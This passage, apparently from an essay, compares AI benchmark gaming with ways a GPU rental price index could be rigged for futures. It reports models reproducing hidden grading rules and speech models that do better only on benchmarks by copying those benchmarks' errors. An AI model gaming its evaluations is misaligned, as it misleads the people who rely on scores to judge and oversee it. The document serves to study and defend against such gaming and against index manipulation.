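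Models may also have seen the hidden tests that grade their work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro produced grading rules it had not been given on 9 of 63 computer-terminal tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though these could have come from a music textbook. An earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker gives stronger evidence, because K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

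### Models that do better only on the test

The clearest evidence that models behave differently on a benchmark comes from speech recognition. The official transcripts of some public speech benchmarks contain mistakes. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that models tuned to a benchmark often reproduce these mistakes instead of the words in the recording, and that most of the models tested failed at least one check of this kind. According to *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), models transcribe the same speech faithfully when given too little of the surrounding audio to pick up the benchmark's cues. A lower error rate on such a benchmark may therefore mean only that a model has learned to recognize the benchmark.

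A company can also raise its score by choosing which model to enter. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

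Epoch AI uses the word "benchmaxxing" for prioritizing benchmark scores over the abilities they are meant to measure. Epoch suggests that closed models might lead open ones by more than benchmarks show if open developers concentrate on a few well-tested subjects.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated selective reporting at Chatbot Arena, using data on two million votes and 243 models. It found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. During a three-month period shortly before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private versions on the site and Google had 10.

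To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ratings are within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a developer who may pick the higher rating benefits from random error. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated two standard errors too high, or about 22 points, which would imply a 53% chance of beating an equally good model.

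LMArena estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would raise a score by about 11 points, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, another 3,000 votes would halve the gain and 27,000 would reduce it to about one point. Singh and colleagues' simulations show larger gains, but LMArena points out that these depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. The Singh paper also gives conflicting figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

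New votes can't remove a gain that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, which received ratings of 1097 and 1059. If voters prefer one version, its higher rating correctly measures their preferences. The rating becomes misleading when people read it as a measure of general ability, or when researchers use Arena to check an index such as the ECI.

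The two sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that training on such data can raise a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that win rates on Arena would rise as much. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product.

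LMArena has since changed some of its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it lets every developer test several versions. It still shares private results only with the developer, though Singh and colleagues wanted all of them published.

### How a provider could move a rent index

The CFTC asks what would stop a GPU provider from manipulating an index used to settle futures. It names three methods: changing a posted rate, steering capacity toward or away from a venue whose trades feed the index, and trading or refusing to trade while the publisher is collecting prices. It is concerned that GPU suppliers may be the firms best able to move the price. It gives no example of anyone manipulating an index in these ways.

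Suppose five providers post hourly prices for the same chip, and one of them changes its price:

| Posted prices (dollars) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20, 2.30, 2.40, 2.60, 2.80 | 2.46 | 2.40 |
| The most expensive provider goes from 2.80 to 3.80 | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| The cheapest provider goes from 2.20 to 2.90 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

The most expensive provider can raise the mean without limit by raising its price, but this doesn't change the median. The cheapest provider can raise the median by setting its price above the current median, but only as far as the next price, $2.60.

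On CME's planned contract of 730 GPU-hours, a 20-cent rise in the index is worth $146. If the cheapest provider held 1,000 contracts that gain when the index rises, it would make $146,000. Suppose raising its price loses it all the customers for the 200 GPUs it normally rents out on demand, or $10,560 a day in revenue. The scheme is then profitable if the contract settles on a single day's index. If the contract settles on a 30-day average, a one-day jump earns $4,867, less than the revenue lost that day, and keeping the price up all month loses $316,800 in revenue, more than the $146,000 gain. But with 3,000 contracts, the provider would earn $438,000 from a month-long increase, which exceeds the lost revenue.

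Averaging therefore works best with a limit on how many contracts one firm can hold. Exchanges often base such limits on the supply available for delivery. There is no settled way to measure that supply for something that can't be stored and is mostly under private contract, as Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) note in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, a law firm's summary of the CFTC's questions.

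A provider can move an index without reporting a false price by shifting capacity to deals the publisher can't see. In the invented market used earlier to compare quotes and trades, the publisher could see 6,000 GPU-hours at an average of $2.55. If Provider C moved its 3,000 hours at $2.50 to a private deal, the index would rise to $2.60 although every customer paid the same as before. A sham trade during the observation window could raise the index further. If a provider rented 1,000 hours to its own affiliate at $4.00, the money would stay within the group, but the index would rise from $2.55 to $2.76.

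### The precedent of Libor

Libor, the London interbank offered rate, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow, whether or not it had borrowed anything. For the dollar rate, the publisher took submissions from 16 banks, dropped the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the rest. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result.

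Some traders asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's rates to adjust them in favor of the bank's derivatives. Even very small changes were profitable, since a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 on a three-month contract covering $10 billion. During the financial crisis, banks had another reason to submit falsely low rates, because a high rate suggested that other banks did not trust them. Dropping the highest and lowest submissions did little to correct this when several banks wanted to look healthy at once. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million for conduct dating back to 2005, and other banks later paid more.

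In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They call for an index to be based on genuine trades between independent parties in an active market. A publisher may use quotes or expert judgment when trades are scarce, but it has to explain which data take priority. It also has to manage conflicts of interest, hold anyone who submits data to a code of conduct, keep records, and have an independent auditor review its work. Regulators eventually replaced Libor instead of repairing it, and most dollar Libor contracts moved to a rate based on actual overnight loans.

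An index of GPU trades follows these principles more closely than an index of posted rental prices, as long as there are many trades and the parties are independent. The CFTC notes that a few participants run or dominate some of the venues.

### What the defenses cost

Keeping test questions secret makes them harder to memorize, but it also stops outsiders from finding faulty ones. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) adds that secrecy doesn't help when the questions come from public material, which a model may already have learned. Automatic searches for overlap between tests and training data also miss reworded questions. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, a fairly small model trained on reworded test items reached GPT-4's level.

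Replacing old questions limits the damage from leaks, but each new set needs checking. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of that benchmark, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that were sound, so the top model must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because their tests were too lax.

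Combining many tests makes an index harder to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats datasets as voters and examines how many of them a developer must train on to reach first place. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the smallest such set. But a developer doesn't need the smallest set if it can train on more datasets than necessary.

Filters that remove unusual prices can create new ways to manipulate an index. CF Benchmarks' draft index drops a provider whose average price moves by more than 33%. In the example above, the cheapest provider's increase is 32%, so the filter keeps it. The most expensive provider's increase is 36%, so the filter removes it, and the mean of the other four is $2.375, lower than before any price changed. A provider that gains when the index falls could get itself removed on purpose. CF Benchmarks would not publish a mean of only four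 providers, but it would repeat the previous value, which helps anyone who profits from the old price.

A minimum trading volume reduces the effect of each sham trade. If the index were calculated from 60,000 genuine GPU-hours instead of 6,000, the 1,000-hour trade at $4.00 would move it by about 2 cents instead of 21. But a high minimum could leave the market without a price during a shortage, when users need one most.

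Outside auditors can check whether trades were genuine only if they can see the contracts. The CFTC asks whether exchanges should have to arrange data sharing with every provider and venue that feeds an index. Some providers would probably rather leave the index than share their records, and each departure would give the remaining providers more influence. Ornn wants the CFTC to apply its existing rules flexibly while keeping protections against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*).

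### How incentives can improve an index

Incentives can also improve the data. A company that hedges its compute rental costs has a reason to share invoices with the index publisher and to complain when the published price looks wrong. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench tasks, and it is unlikely to have paid for that if nobody had cared about the scores.

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea gave a theoretical argument in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that manipulation can make market prices more accurate. Someone who pushes a price away from its true value creates a chance to profit, which can attract informed traders who correct the price. This protects the price of a futures contract more than the index behind it. If a provider can move the index on settlement day, informed traders make money by predicting the manipulated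 number, and their trades don't correct the index.

### Evidence that an index has held up

The lack of a scandal is weak evidence that an index is accurate, since Barclays began making false Libor submissions seven years before it settled with regulators. Comparing an index's error before and after people gained a reason to move it would be more informative. For GPU rents, an auditor could collect customers' invoices for several months before and after futures launch. If the gap between the index and the invoices grew only during the hours used to settle the futures, manipulation would be a likely explanation. The auditor could also track the gap for a chip without futures, because a shortage could widen it too.

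The makers of a capability test could write all the questions together, publish a random half and keep the rest sealed. Random selection would make the halves about equally hard, so if models started scoring higher on the published half after developers began advertising their scores, that would point to contamination or tuning. The makers would have to use the sealed half sparingly, because each use gives developers a chance to see the questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes an easier check, which looks for unusual shifts in scores on one benchmark relative to another after the first benchmark's release.

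A publisher can also test its index by attacking it. Xiao and Cheng did something similar when they added models known to be contaminated and measured how far those models fell. The publisher of a rent index could feed false quotes and sham trades into a private copy of the index, then calculate what each attack would cost in the real market. The index is reasonably safe if the cheapest successful attack costs more than the largest permitted futures position could earn.
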